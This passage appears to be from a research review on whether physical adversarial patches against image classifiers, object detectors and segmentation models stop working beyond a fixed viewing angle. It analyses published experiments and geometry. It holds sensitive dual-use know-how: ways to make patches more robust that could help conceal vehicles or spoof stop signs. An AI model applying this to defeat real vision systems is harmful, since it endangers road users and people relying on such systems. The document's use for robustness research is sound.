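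The two rows may differ because they cover different angles. "Over 45°" has no upper limit, and a patch appears at 69% of its full width at 46° but only 17% at 80°. If most of the close-up photographs were taken at very steep angles and most of the others just past 45°, a single cutoff near 60° or 70° could fit both rows.

The rows may also contain different objects. Each object had its own patch and target class, and these vary a lot in how well they work. If the laptop's patch was weak and most of the steep close-ups showed the laptop, distance would explain little of the contrast.

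Closeness could have contributed to the failures. At short range, the near edge of a turned patch appears much larger than the far edge, and the patches' training included little of this distortion. Training also varied the patch's size only from 0.7 to 1.25 times the original, equivalent to distances from 0.8 to 1.43 times that of the anchor view. But the patches succeeded in 62.57% of near-frontal views within a metre, so closeness alone was not enough to make them fail.

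Glare on the paper is a less likely explanation. The AdvScene renderings take the patch's colours from the digital anchor image, so they contain no glare from the print, but they show the same difference (0.00% against 61.63%). The camera positions, objects and patterns are apparently enough to cause this difference.

The paper and its appendix also don't define "angle". Yuan and Zhang call the steep views "oblique", which suggests they measured the angle from the patch's face. If they measured it from the anchor view instead, and took that view from one side, a camera 50° away could be looking at the patch almost head-on.

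The contrast is weak evidence against a single cutoff angle for all settings, because 66.89% success somewhere beyond 45° is compatible with complete failure beyond 70°. Success rates for each object in steps of 5° would be much more informative, and Yuan and Zhang already have the photographs to calculate them.

Other physical tests have also found uneven effects of angle. When Bagley and colleagues showed patches on a screen to a person detector, the effect weakened more or less steadily as the angle increased to 45° on either side, as they expected, but it sometimes remained strong at the steepest angles. *The Outline of Deception* reports that printed patches on traffic signs fooled a classifier about equally often at all the angles tested, but less often as distance grew.

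### How a pasted patch can mislead

The overlays predicted 59.85% success in the steep close-up views, where the printed patches almost never worked. The overlays and the AdvScene renderings used the same patch design and the same clean scene, so the difference in their results must come from how each method puts the patch into the picture.

Yuan and Zhang explain that an overlay can keep the patch looking as if it faces the camera, while a real patch turns with the surface beneath it. Their results fit this explanation, since the overlays' success within a metre rose from 50% to 60% as the angle grew, which would be odd if the patch were getting narrower. But they also write that they transformed the patch geometrically to match each view, and a correct homography would have narrowed it. They do not specify the transformation, so the exact cause of the error is uncertain.

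Lennon and colleagues also pasted patches into photographs, but the same error probably does not affect the collapse they found near 60°, because their homographies narrow the patch as it turns. An overlay that stayed too wide would also make the attack look too effective at steep angles, which would hide a collapse.

Some direct evidence suggests that correct warping gets the geometry roughly right. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) rotated a printed patch about three axes in front of a camera, then repeated the rotations digitally with the patch at a matching size. In both versions, the patch kept disrupting an object detector within about 40° of out-of-plane rotation and stopped working beyond about 20° of roll. The digital patch was stronger throughout, but its success depended on angle in much the same way.

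*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) compared real patches with digital ones, using photographs of 11 traffic signs, each taken with and without a printed patch in four settings. A full perspective warp placed the digital patch's corners with about a third less error than only moving and resizing the patch.

Digital tests often overestimate how well printed patches work. When Hingun and colleagues left out realistic lighting, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points against one detector and 14 against another, a larger effect than the choice of warp had. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), a digital patch lowered a detector's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55, while the printed version lowered it only to 0.88.

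Digital tests can also be misleading about which design will work best in print. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) found that strips placed around a car worked best digitally, but a patch on its roof worked best once printed. They attribute this to the roof patch being more consistently visible.

Lennon and colleagues' simulation also differs from a real scene because the patch turned while the photograph behind it stayed the same. When a camera moves to one side of a real stop sign, it sees the sign and any sticker on it at the same angle, so the sticker still covers the same share of the sign. The sign may also be harder to recognise from there, which would leave the patch with less evidence to outweigh. Real stickers might therefore work at steeper angles than the simulation suggests, although printing and lighting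 might make them fail at shallower ones. The collapse probably happens with printed patches too, but the angle could be noticeably smaller or larger.

### What 99.30% agreement means

Yuan and Zhang report that AdvScene's renderings agree with the physical tests to 99.30%, compared with 93.54% for the overlays. Agreement here is 100% minus the difference in success rate from the physical tests. The printed patches succeeded in 45.26% of views and the renderings in 45.96%.

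This measure compares average rates and does not check whether the rendering and the print succeeded in the same views. In principle, the two could disagree on 91% of the images and still score 99.30%. The close match in several separate ranges makes such an extreme case implausible, but the share of images on which the two agree would be a better test.

Errors in different ranges also cancel out in the overall average, because AdvScene slightly underestimated success in some ranges and overestimated it in others. Averaging the agreement across the eight ranges, weighted equally, gives about 94% for AdvScene and 81% for the overlays. AdvScene is still clearly better, but it is less accurate than the headline figure suggests.

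Its largest errors come beyond three metres, where it predicted 42.17% success from the front but the printed patches reached only 24.70%. The overlays were slightly closer there, but they underestimated success. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the 3D model or the camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels, so they rely mainly on results from near and medium distances. They report no physical results for views that are both beyond three metres and beyond 45°.

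### Moving the camera around 59 objects

After this check, Yuan and Zhang applied AdvScene to 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects photographed from many sides. They attacked three classifiers: a Vision Transformer, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. They varied each of the nine viewing conditions separately from the anchor view, using 91 values per condition and three noisy versions of each value, which gave 2,457 views per scene.

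Targeted success was highest near the anchor view and dropped sharply as the camera moved away from it. Changing the camera's direction, position, distance or zoom clearly reduced success, while changing its roll had the least effect. A patch that works in the picture its maker used may therefore fail when photographed from most other positions.

But foreshortening can't explain all of this, because success also dropped clearly when the camera only turned on the spot, which Yuan and Zhang call yaw. The object may have left the picture at the largest turns, but the training probably contributed too, because it shifted the patch by at most 12 pixels. For a camera with a 60° field of view and an image 224 pixels wide, that corresponds to a turn of about 3.5°.

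The result for *azimuth*, the camera's movement around the object, best matches Lennon and colleagues' yaw experiment. Attack success dropped here too, but these patches had almost no training for steep views. The sweep is therefore good evidence that ordinary patches work only from a narrow range of viewpoints, but weak evidence about how wide that range could be with better training.

The physical tests suggest that the effect of angle may depend on distance, but these sweeps cannot confirm this because they vary only one condition at a time. They also express distance as a multiple of the anchor distance, which differs between scenes, so it is hard to tell which views fall within the three metres where the physical check best supported the renderings. That check used only a Vision Transformer, so the accuracy of the renderings for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt is an assumption.

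### Errors that happen without a patch

Untargeted attacks remained effective over a wider range of views than targeted ones, partly because any wrong label counts as a success. Untargeted success rates also include mistakes the classifier would have made without a patch, and these may be more common at awkward angles.

Yuan and Zhang correct for this with a measure called *attack gain*. They render every view with and without the patch, then subtract one error rate from the other:

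$$\text{attack gain} = \text{error rate with the patch} - \text{error rate without it}.$$

Suppose a classifier mislabels a bench in 30% of frontal views with a patch and 5% without one. From the side, it mislabels the bench in 80% of views with the patch and 70% without it. The classifier makes more mistakes from the side, but the patch is less effective there because it raises the error rate by only 10 percentage points, compared with 25 from the front.

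By this measure, untargeted attacks on all three classifiers still worked best near the anchor view and weakened when the angle or distance changed a lot. The classifiers' ordinary mistakes therefore don't fully explain the attacks' wider reach.

At steep angles, the classifier's existing errors limit the attack gain. If it already fails in 90% of views without a patch, the gain cannot exceed 10 percentage points. A small gain can mean either that the patch has stopped working or that the classifier was already failing in most views.

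The comparison also does not separate the effect of the pattern from that of the paper it is printed on, which covered 20% of the object by default. Braunegg and colleagues saw signs that the sheet itself can cause errors. Beyond 45°, their Faster R-CNN patches never made the detector report the chosen object, but it reported some other false object in seven of the nine pictures. Kites and umbrellas were common false detections across all the patches at these angles, perhaps because a brightly coloured sheet seen from the side resembles a kite or umbrella. Photographing a sheet with a random pattern of similar colours from the same positions would show how many of these errors depend on the adversarial design.

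## Whether segmentation models and detectors show the same cutoff

Lennon and colleagues found the collapse near 60° in a single classifier, using patches designed to make it give one chosen wrong answer. Cars and drones often use object detectors or segmentation models instead, and most patches against those models are designed to hide something. The angle at which such patches fail varies widely across studies, with some failing almost completely at 30° and others still working at 70°.

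### A roof decal seen from the air

The most detailed figures come from Shrestha and colleagues, who placed a simulated decal measuring two metres by two metres on vehicle roofs and viewed it from the air. Their main target was SegFormer-B0, a small segmentation model whose weights they had. They tested the decal in 2,534 views of a box truck and two pickups that they had not used to optimise it.

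Without the decal, the model found the vehicle in 1,800 of these views. A vehicle counted as found if the predicted and true outlines overlapped by at least half of their combined area. The attack succeeded if the model found the vehicle without the decal but not with it. In the table, 0° is directly overhead, where the camera sees the decal face-on. The last column is calculated for the middle of each band and assumes a constant altitude.

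| Angle from overhead | Views tested | Success | Decal's area in the image, compared with overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 357 | 28.9% | 99% |
| 10–20° | 217 | 22.6% | 90% |
| 20–30° | 192 | 17.2% | 74% |
| 30–40° | 394 | 7.4% | 55% |
| 40–50° | 328 | 4.0% | 35% |
| 50–60° | 228 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 60–70° | 80 | 0.0% | 8% |

The decal's success declined gradually as the viewing angle increased, with no sharp drop at 60°. By 30–40°, it had lost about three quarters of the success it had from overhead, and by 60° it had lost almost all of it.

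The zero in the last row is weak evidence for a cutoff. If the 80 views were independent, a true success rate of up to about 3.7% would be compatible with it at the 95% confidence level. The uncertainty is larger than that because the views show at most three vehicles. The 0.9% in the row above comes from only two successes, and at that rate 80 independent views would produce no successes about half the time.

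Shrestha and colleagues optimised the decal only on views within 8° of overhead, which also limits the comparison with the classifier. The decal is therefore best compared with the patches that Lennon and colleagues trained only on face-on views, which also lost much of their success well before 60°. The aerial study can't show how far training on tilted views would have extended the decal's range.

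The choice of model mattered at least as much as the angle. Near overhead, the same decal succeeded in 1% to 88% of views, depending on the model. On the segmentation models where the decal worked well, its success rate fell steadily as the angle increased. On two others, the rate never exceeded 12% and rose and fell without a clear pattern.

### A cargo marking and a grey square

To separate the pattern's effect from that of covering the roof, Shrestha and colleagues tested a *size-matched control* in the same views, using the unoptimised cargo marking they had started from. The marking hid the vehicle from SegFormer-B0 in only 0.1% of views, and the rate stayed near zero at every angle and altitude. They conclude that the decline with angle is due to the optimised pattern and not to having an object on the roof.

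The role of optimisation is less clear when the decal is compared with a plain grey square of the same size, which hid the vehicle in 8.2% of views, against 12.7% for the decal. By this comparison, optimisation accounts for only about a third of the decal's success, rather than nearly all of it as in the comparison with the cargo marking. The marking may look enough like a normal part of a truck to keep the vehicle recognisable, unlike a blank square.

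The paper doesn't report the grey square's success at each angle, so some of the decline in the table could come from the covered area taking up less of the image, whatever pattern is on it.

### Tilting the view also adds distance

Success also fell sharply with altitude. In views from almost directly overhead, it was 69.1% at 19–30 metres, 18.2% at 30–40 metres, 6.7% at 40–50 metres and 3.6% at 50–63 metres. Shrestha and colleagues note that both declines are consistent with each image pixel averaging more of the printed detail.

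The table of angles combines the effects of angle and distance, because a camera at a fixed altitude gets farther from the vehicle as it moves to one side. At an angle $\theta$ from overhead, the decal's area in the image is $\cos^3\theta$ times its overhead value, or one eighth at 60°. From 20 metres directly overhead, the decal covers about 71 × 71 pixels of the rendered frame. At the same altitude and 60°, the vehicle is 40 metres away and the decal covers about 36 × 18 pixels. Lennon and colleagues kept the distance constant, so their patches still had half their area at 60° and would have shrunk to an eighth only at about 83°.

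The altitude figures allow a rough check on how much of the decline comes from lost pixels alone. A tilted decal covers as many pixels as one seen from directly overhead at an altitude of

$$H = \frac{h}{\cos^{3/2}\theta}.$$

At 45°, $H$ is 1.68 times the real altitude. Views from 20 to 30 metres therefore match overhead views from about 34 to 50 metres, where the success rate was roughly 7 to 18%. Views from higher up match overhead views from above 50 metres, where the success rate was about 4% at best. A mix of these views should give a success rate of a few per cent, and the measured rate at 40–50° was 4.0%. At 65°, even a view from 20 metres matches an overhead view from 73 metres, which is higher than any altitude in the study.

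So lost pixels could explain most of the decline, without any special effect of angle. The check is too coarse to rule one out, because it relies on wide altitude bands and an unknown mix of altitudes at each angle. But it suggests that the aerial study and the classifier experiment reached zero in the same range of angles partly by coincidence. A test at a constant line-of-sight distance, such as 40 metres, would separate the effect of lost pixels from any special effect of angle.

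Unlike a poster on a wall, a roof decal has a further disadvantage from the side because it mostly erases only the part of the vehicle it covers. Of the vehicle's visible pixels, Shrestha and colleagues' decal removed an average of 11.1% from the model's output inside the decal's outline and only another 1.9% outside it. From overhead, the roof is nearly all that is visible, but at an angle the sides come into view. For a box-shaped van as tall as it is wide, seen broadside at 60° from overhead, the roof makes up only about 37% of the visible surface.

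This dependence on coverage comes from using one decal for every view. When Shrestha and colleagues fitted a separate unconstrained patch to each of 24 overhead pictures, every attack succeeded, and the patches removed 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch outlines.

### Four detectors with almost nothing to lose

Shrestha and colleagues also tested the decal against four object detectors. Its success rate stayed between 0 and 11% at every angle, with no clear trend. The decal hardly affected the detectors at any angle, so the lack of a trend doesn't show that it tolerated steep angles.

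Raw success rates can be misleading, as they are for RetinaNet, the one detector used in the optimisation. The decal hid the vehicle in 3.2% of views at 15° and 5.5% at 65°, but the control's rate rose more, from 2.6% to 5.4%. The optimised pattern's own contribution therefore fell from about 0.6 percentage points at 15° to 0.1 at 65°.

Testing the printed decal adds little evidence about angle. Shrestha and colleagues photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles, close enough that they resembled real vehicles seen from the air. In 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of altitudes, the decal never hid the vehicle from the detector. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is therefore 13.3%, which is consistent with the simulated near-overhead rate of 12.1%.

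Even that bound may be too tight, because the photographs came from only seven camera poses. If the photographs from each pose count as a single trial, the bound rises to about 35%. All the photographs were also taken from nearly overhead. The printed test could not cover segmentation because the model found the vehicle in only five of the 24 photographs taken without a decal.

Other roof patches have been much more effective against detectors. In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed a patch to hide vehicles in both ordinary and infrared images. In ordinary images it succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 3 to 6% for plain coloured boards, so covering the roof explains very little of its success. The weak results in the other study are probably due more to its decal, which had to stay close to a cargo design in printable colours, than to detectors in general.

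Long and colleagues also printed their patches on 1.2-metre boards, put them on car roofs and filmed them from drones. They list the patches as effective up to 90 or 100 metres away and at angles up to 50° or 60°. The upper angle is similar to limits reported elsewhere, but they do not say what success rate counts as effective. They also define the angle in two ways, first as the vehicle's heading relative to the camera and later as the angle between the patch and the camera. When the camera is overhead, a change of heading mostly rotates the patch within the image, so it is hard to know whether their limit has anything to do with foreshortening.

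### People and objects seen from the side

An early experiment found that a patch failed at much smaller angles. In *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting* (2021), Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues photographed 18 people from seven angles and two distances. They pasted a patch meant to hide people into the front view and used a homography to transfer it to the other views. They label the front view 90°, so their "60°" view is 30° from the front. The table measures angles from the front and gives the share of people that the detector YOLOv2 missed. Without a patch, YOLOv2 missed nobody.

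| Angle from the front | Patch trained on front views (one side / other side) | Patch trained on front views and one 30° view (same side / other side) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 61% | 72% |
| 30° | 8% / 7% | 0% / 4% |
| 60° | 25% / 7% | 28% / 18% |
| 85° | 29% / 17% | 35% / 17% |

The patches lost nearly all their effect by 30°, where a flat surface still appears 87% as wide, so foreshortening alone probably does not explain the failure. Adding a 30° view to the training did not help at that angle. This may be because the training pasted the patch flat onto those photographs, so the images showed people from the side but never a turned patch.

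The partial recovery at steeper angles is even stranger, since a flat patch viewed at 85° appears only 9% as wide as it does from the front. A homography is exact only for flat surfaces, and Tarchoun and colleagues calculated theirs from points they matched by hand. The transferred patch may therefore have covered the wrong part of the person or appeared too wide. Each view also had at most 36 photographs. The experiment usefully drew attention to the problem, but it doesn't give a reliable curve.

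Schack and colleagues avoided the problem of the changing object by turning only the patch. They printed small patches, held them partly over a person's picture, a cup, a bottle and a tennis racket, and recorded the YOLOv5 detector's confidence in each object. Without a patch, confidence ranged from 0.67 to 0.92. A face-on patch lowered it to between 0 and 0.19. When they turned the patch 60° about one of the two out-of-plane axes, confidence recovered to between 0.59 and 0.85 in seven of eight cases (four objects, each with the patch turned both ways).

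The exception was the cup, whose confidence was 0.66 with the patch turned one way but only 0.14 with it turned the other. A flat patch looks equally narrow in both directions, so something else must have caused the difference, such as glare or which part of the cup the patch covered. The patches kept more of their effect when turned about the other out-of-plane axis, with confidence at 0.40 or below in three of eight cases. These patches had mostly failed by 60°, but the experiment used 30° steps, so it cannot show where the main loss began.

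Bagley and colleagues' superpixel patches sometimes still had a strong effect at 45°, which is consistent with a cutoff at 60° or 70°. A patch viewed at 45° still appears at 71% of its full width, and they tested no angles beyond 45° to either side or 20° up or down.

Bagley and colleagues' set-up may also have favoured the patch. The screen and the cardboard figure behind it were both flat, so they looked narrower together as the camera moved to the side. A real person has depth and narrows much less, which leaves more of the body visible around the patch. However, they also tested a blank screen and random noise for comparison, so the set-up alone cannot explain the effect. In a smaller demonstration with real people, the patches failed in most of the rotated and shifted positions.

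*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* describes the success of its 24 cm printed patch at 30° as acceptable. That is a better result than Tarchoun and colleagues got, but the paper's tests stopped at 30°.

### Hiding an object can take less

A detector reports an object only if its score passes a threshold, so a patch meant to hide the object only has to lower the score below that threshold. Shrestha and colleagues show a few cases in which their decal defeated RetinaNet. The vehicle's score fell from between 0.57 and 0.90 to between 0.42 and 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.50.

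A targeted patch against a thousand-class model is harder to make work because it must raise one class's score above those of the other 999. As a patch turns and loses detail, it might still lower an object's score after it can no longer force a chosen class. If so, hiding attacks should keep working at steeper angles than targeted ones.

An object that is harder to recognise from the side or from far away gets a lower score, so the patch has less to suppress. This is probably why the unoptimised marking hid vehicles from RetinaNet about twice as often at 65° as at 15°. Bagley and colleagues likewise found that detectors' confidence in the cardboard figures fell with distance, even without a patch.

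Yet several hiding patches failed earlier than the classifier patches. Most of them had little or no training on steep views, whereas Lennon and colleagues trained some patches on yaw of up to 60°. A roof decal or a patch on a person's chest also covers a smaller share of the object as other sides come into view. These differences could easily outweigh the advantage of an easier task. None of the studies varies the task while keeping the patch, training and viewpoint the same.

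### False stop signs at seventy degrees

The clearest success at viewing angles beyond 60° comes from patches that make a model detect a nonexistent object instead of hiding a real one. Ji and colleagues used an image generator to make patches that detectors would report as stop signs. They prompted it with descriptions such as "a blue square stop sign" plus an artificial word, and adjusted the word's numerical representation until the pictures scored well with YOLOv5 from different angles. They trained on nine angles, including 60° and 75° to either side.

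The experiment used 25 patches printed on A4 paper, each photographed outdoors at a fixed distance and at angles from −70° to 70° in 10° steps. The best version of the method made five detectors report a stop sign in 65.86% of tests on average. The rate was 89.60% for RT-DETR and 83.73% for Faster R-CNN, but only 27.73% for YOLOv3.

The paper gives no table of success by angle, but its averages imply a minimum number of successes at the steepest angles. Each detector was tested on 25 patches at 15 angles, or 375 tests, and RT-DETR detected a stop sign in 336 of them. Even if every test at the 11 angles within 50° of face-on succeeded, those would account for only 275. At least 61 of the 100 tests at 60° and 70° must therefore have succeeded, including at least 11 of the 50 at 70°. For Faster R-CNN, the same calculation gives at least 39 successes in the 100 tests at 60° and 70°.

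Ji and colleagues chose these 25 patches from a larger set, so the rates may be higher than for a typical patch. In further tests with ten patches at each of three sites, RT-DETR's rates were 88%, 69% and 85%. The 88% rate would also be impossible without some successes at 70°.

Many of the patches look like stop signs, which is a more serious complication. Some of the descriptions asked for a red octagon with white symbols. In a separate digital comparison, pictures of unmodified stop signs scored 92% across the viewing angles when they were large in the image and 87% when they were small. Pictures with the wrong shape scored 52% when large and 20% when small. The normal features of a stop sign evidently account for much of the patches' success, and detectors may recognize those features at steep angles because their training photographs show real signs from many sides. By contrast, a patch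 made with the 2017 method of Brown and colleagues failed in all of the physical tests.

Ji and colleagues also tried optimising patches pixel by pixel, which is closer to how Lennon and colleagues made theirs. These patches did well at the angles and against the detector used in training, but poorly at other angles and against other detectors. If the training angles were the same nine, some of that success came at 60° and 75°. This would be the most direct sign so far that training at steep angles can move the cutoff, but the paper reports the comparison only in a chart that doesn't separate the results by angle.

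The patches were flat sheets of paper, and at 70° a camera sees only a third of their width. RT-DETR still detected a stop sign in at least a fifth of the tests at that angle. So foreshortening this severe does not by itself stop a flat pattern from producing a chosen output, however much of the effect comes from resemblance.

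## In what sense the limit is fundamental

Lennon and colleagues call the cutoff "fundamental", which could mean that every flat static patch stops working at some angle short of 90°, that this angle is close to 60°, or that no optimisation can move the cutoff, wherever it lies. Geometry almost proves that a cutoff exists. Where it lies and whether training can move it depend on the camera, the classifier and the optimisation, so only experiments can answer those questions.

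### Every flat patch fails before it is edge-on

A flat patch must stop working before it is edge-on to the camera if three premises hold: its width in the image shrinks towards zero as yaw approaches 90°, the camera records a finite amount of detail, and the attack needs at least some of the pattern to be visible.

The premise about width holds however the patch is trained. It follows from the exact projection formula as well as the small-patch approximation, provided that half the patch's width is less than its distance from the camera.

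The premise about the camera is just as secure, but it doesn't give a useful limit. An ordinary digital image stores each colour in 256 steps, so a strip that covers less than about 1/500 of a pixel's width almost never changes a recorded value. The 55-pixel patch from the earlier calculations becomes that narrow at 89.998°, and beyond that angle the classifier receives practically the same picture with or without the patch. Even if the patch must be at least one pixel wide, the limit only falls to 89°.

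Any lower figure has to come from the third premise, and how much visible pattern an attack needs is an empirical question. Bagley and colleagues' coarsest patterns, those with fewer than about 1,000 regions of colour, failed, which suggests that the minimum is substantial. But their experiment limited the detail in the design, not in the camera's image, so it provides only indirect evidence about resolution.

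Some models may need much less visible detail. Ji and colleagues prompted an image generator for stop signs in the wrong colour and measured how often detectors still reported a stop sign across a range of viewing angles. YOLOv5's average detection rate fell from 56.64% to 21.17%, so it relies heavily on colour. Colour survives severe squeezing far better than fine detail. RT-DETR's average fell only from 74.96% to 71.75%. The minimum visible pattern therefore probably differs between models, even for the same object.

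### Why geometry gives no universal angle

Suppose that an attack needs the patch to be at least $m$ pixels wide. Since its width at yaw $\psi$ is about $fs\cos\psi/d$, the cutoff angle is

$$\psi_c = \arccos\left(\frac{m\,d}{f\,s}\right).$$

If $md$ is larger than $fs$, the patch fails even face-on. The formula contains the patch's size $s$, its distance $d$ and the camera's focal length in pixels $f$, while $m$ depends on the model and the task. Taking $m = 19$ puts the cutoff for the 55-pixel patch at 70°, in line with the classifier experiment. Other set-ups then have very different cutoffs:

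| Change to the set-up | Face-on width (pixels) | Predicted cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 70° |
| Patch twice as large, or twice the resolution | 111 | 80° |
| Patch four times as large, or four times the resolution | 222 | 85° |
| Camera twice as far away | 28 | 47° |
| Camera three times as far away | 18 | Fails even face-on |

These numbers only illustrate the formula, because Lennon and colleagues did not report their patch's size. The real requirement may also depend on area or detail as well as width. Even so, the geometry does not fix the limit at 60° or 70°, because the limiting angle changes if an attacker prints a larger patch or a car maker installs a sharper camera.

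The successes at 70° against object detectors are consistent with this explanation. In their digital tests, Ji and colleagues used patches of 150 × 150 pixels in images of 1600 × 900. At 70°, such a patch would still be about 51 pixels wide before the detector resized the image. This doesn't prove that the extra pixels caused the successes, since many of these patches also resembled stop signs, but it shows that an angle means little unless the resolution is also given.

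Yuan and Zhang's finding that patches of every size weakened at oblique angles is consistent with the formula, which predicts that larger patches also fail, only later. Their training also included very little perspective distortion, so even a large patch may have failed for lack of training long before its image had too few pixels.

### The patches never trained beyond sixty degrees

The most direct objection to calling the cutoff fixed is that nobody tried very hard to move it. Lennon and colleagues trained patches on yaw of up to 60° and found almost no success at 70°, but the patches may have failed there simply because their training didn't include that angle.

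Patches trained only to 20° reached zero at about the same angle as those trained to 60°. The benefit of widening the training range also shrank, and the last step added only 0.04 to the best classes' mAST.

The shrinking gains from training at easier angles cannot rule out a larger gain from training to 75°, because none of those steps included views between 60° and 75°. If training to 75° produced 50% success in that range and changed nothing else, it would add $0.5 \times 15/90 = 0.08$ to the mAST, twice as much as the last step added.

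The fixed point of failure is harder to explain away, but the optimisation may have had little reason to improve steep views. Written as an average of scores, the training objective gives hopeless views almost no influence. If $z_t$ is the raw number behind the target class's score $p_t$, then

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_t} = p_t(1-p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_t} = 1-p_t.$$

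When the target's score is 0.001, a small increase in $z_t$ raises the score at a rate of about 0.001 and its logarithm at a rate of about 0.999. Views in which the patch fails badly therefore contribute little to the gradient of an objective that averages scores. Lennon and colleagues write their objective this way, although their program may have used the logarithm.

Even with the logarithm, steep views would compete with easier ones. If training drew yaw uniformly from ±85°, only about 29% of the views would lie beyond 60° and 18% beyond 70°. A failure under such training would show that one pattern cannot easily work at every angle, but another pattern might still work at 75°.

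A robot experiment comes closer to the missing test. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) attacked a simulated robot gripper that uses a camera on its wrist to reach for a can of tomato soup. They optimised a flat patch over the starting positions from which the robot could normally reach the can, and counted how often the patch drew the robot towards itself instead. It did so in 73.0% of runs at viewing angles below 10°, 15.0% at 60–70° and 10.6% at 70–90°.

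Those last figures are low but not zero, and they are unlikely to be accidental. When the researchers optimised a pattern on a 3D object only to disrupt the robot, not to attract it, the robot went to the object in only 0.04% of runs.

But the robot moves during each run, which can last 60 steps. The angles probably describe its starting position, so it may see the patch from a much better angle a moment later. The target was also a network trained for one reaching task, not a thousand-class model. The result therefore weakens the claim that no flat patch can work at steep angles, but it doesn't show that a classifier's cutoff can change.

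### Patterns stretched in advance

Letters painted on a road look far too long from above because they have to look normal to a driver who sees them at a shallow angle. A patch could use the same trick. If its pattern is stretched horizontally by $1/\cos\alpha$, then at yaw $\psi$ its width relative to the correct proportions is

$$r = \frac{\cos\psi}{\cos\alpha}.$$

Stretching a pattern to look right at 60° only moves the distortion to other angles. The pattern then looks twice as wide as it should from the front and about a third too narrow at 70°.

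Software that compares photographs has to correct for tilt after the picture is taken. *Towards an Accurate and Effective Robot Vision* (2025) explains that software cannot fully undo a tilt once the camera has blurred the picture, but that a matching squeeze in the other direction restores the proportions at a smaller scale. Stretching a pattern before the photograph avoids part of this problem, but only if there is room for it. At 60° of yaw, the assumed patch covers 55 × 28 pixels, so a correctly proportioned square can fill at most 28 × 28, a quarter of the pixels it would have face-on. A sheet twice as wide would restore the full 55 × 55, but it would use more paper and look odd from the front.

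If distorted proportions cause the cutoff, stretching the pattern horizontally should move the cutoff to a steeper angle. Suppose the classifier stops responding when a pattern appears at less than 34% of its proper width, which happens at 70° for an unstretched pattern, and tolerates excess width to the same degree. A pattern stretched to look correct from 45° would appear 1.4 times too wide from the front, well within the tolerance, and would keep working until 76°. Training over ±60° could have found such a compromise, yet the cutoff hardly moved.

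If correcting the proportions were enough, the cutoff should have moved at least slightly. It did not, which counts against distortion as the only cause. The evidence is not very strong, because adversarial patterns rarely consist of one simple shape, and a short optimisation might never find a general stretch that would help. The tolerance may also be asymmetric.

None of these studies optimised a patch for a single steep angle. Yuan and Zhang came closest. They made patches to hide traffic signs from detectors in 3D reconstructions of 28 street scenes from the Waymo dataset, starting each time from a view that was not frontal. The patches' effect depended on which way the camera moved from the starting view, as one would expect of patches adapted to an oblique view. But moving one way also made the sign more oblique or pushed it towards the edge of the picture, which could also explain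 the difference, and the paper does not report how oblique the starting views were.

### Does the number of pixels explain the failure?

At 70° of yaw, the patch in the classifier experiment covered as many pixels as a face-on patch would at a distance of 12, but its proportions were squeezed. If the face-on patch also fails at 12, the loss of pixels or coverage is enough to explain the cutoff. If it succeeds, the squeezing must matter.

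Lennon and colleagues probably have the data to check this. Their distance test covered a range of ten units, which ended at 12 if they centred it on 7. The paper shows the results only as curves and averages, and the averages are not enough to check this. Patches that always worked up to 8.7 and never beyond would get the same average as patches that worked two thirds of the time at every distance, namely 0.67, the best score in the paper.

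Yuan and Zhang's photographs of printed patches allow a rougher comparison. The patches succeeded in 0.19% of views from within a metre and beyond 45°, but in 24.70% of views from beyond three metres and within 15° of the front. If print size and camera zoom are fixed, tripling the distance divides the patch's area in the image by nine, about the same reduction as turning the patch to 84°. So unless the close photographs were taken at more than 84°, the patch covered more pixels in them than in any of the distant ones, yet it failed far more often.

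This rules out pixel count as the whole explanation only if both groups of photographs show prints of the same size. Each patch covered a fixed share of its object, and the objects ranged from an envelope to a stop sign. A full-size stop sign is roughly three times as wide as a book, so its patch would be about three times as wide, which would cancel a threefold difference in distance. If most of the distant views show signs and most of the close ones show books and envelopes, we can learn very little from the comparison. Separate figures for each object would resolve this.

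The same patches also succeeded in 66.89% of views beyond 45° at one to three metres, which is hard to explain with any simple rule based on pixels. But lost pixels could explain most of the decline with angle for the roof decal that Shrestha and colleagues tested from the air.

Distance can also change more than the number of pixels a patch covers. Lee and colleagues' robot was drawn to a patterned 3D object in 61.6% of runs when it started 25 to 36 cm away, and in 97.4% when it started 69 to 80 cm away, even though the object covered only about a sixth as many pixels from the farther positions. Perhaps a robot that starts farther away has more time to veer toward the object. A fair test for a classifier would have to use still pictures and keep the patch and target class the same, changing only the patch's angle or distance.

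### Ordinary pictures seen from the side

The cutoff could be a general limit of the classifier rather than a weakness specific to patches. This would be the case if the classifier also failed to recognise an ordinary photograph of a mailbox hung on a wall at 70° to the camera, where the adversarial "mailbox" pattern fails. Lennon and colleagues did not report this control. It would be easy to add, since Brown and colleagues had already compared their toaster patch with a picture of a real toaster, though not at different angles.

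The nearest evidence comes from stop sign images that Ji and colleagues generated with their prompt for angle robustness, keeping the usual shape, colour and lettering. Five detectors reported a stop sign in 72.96% to 79.61% of views. If the views covered ±90°, as in their other digital tests, perfect detection up to 60° would account for only 66.7%. On that assumption, each detector must have recognised the sign in at least 19% of the views beyond 60°, and the best one in at least 39%. Detectors can evidently recognise some familiar flat objects at steep angles, although a stop sign is an unusually favourable example.

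Older programs that match points between photographs have limits that researchers have measured more directly. The measure is the *transition tilt*, which compares how strongly two views squeeze the same surface along one direction. When one of the views is face-on, the tilt equals $1/\cos\psi$, so it translates into an angle. Yu and Morel reported the following limits in *A fully affine invariant image comparison method* and a companion paper:

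| Method | Approximate limit of transition tilt | Angle, if the other view is face-on |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 2 | 60° |
| Harris-Affine and Hessian-Affine | 2.5 | 66° |
| MSER | 10 | 84° |
| ASIFT | At least 36 | 88° |

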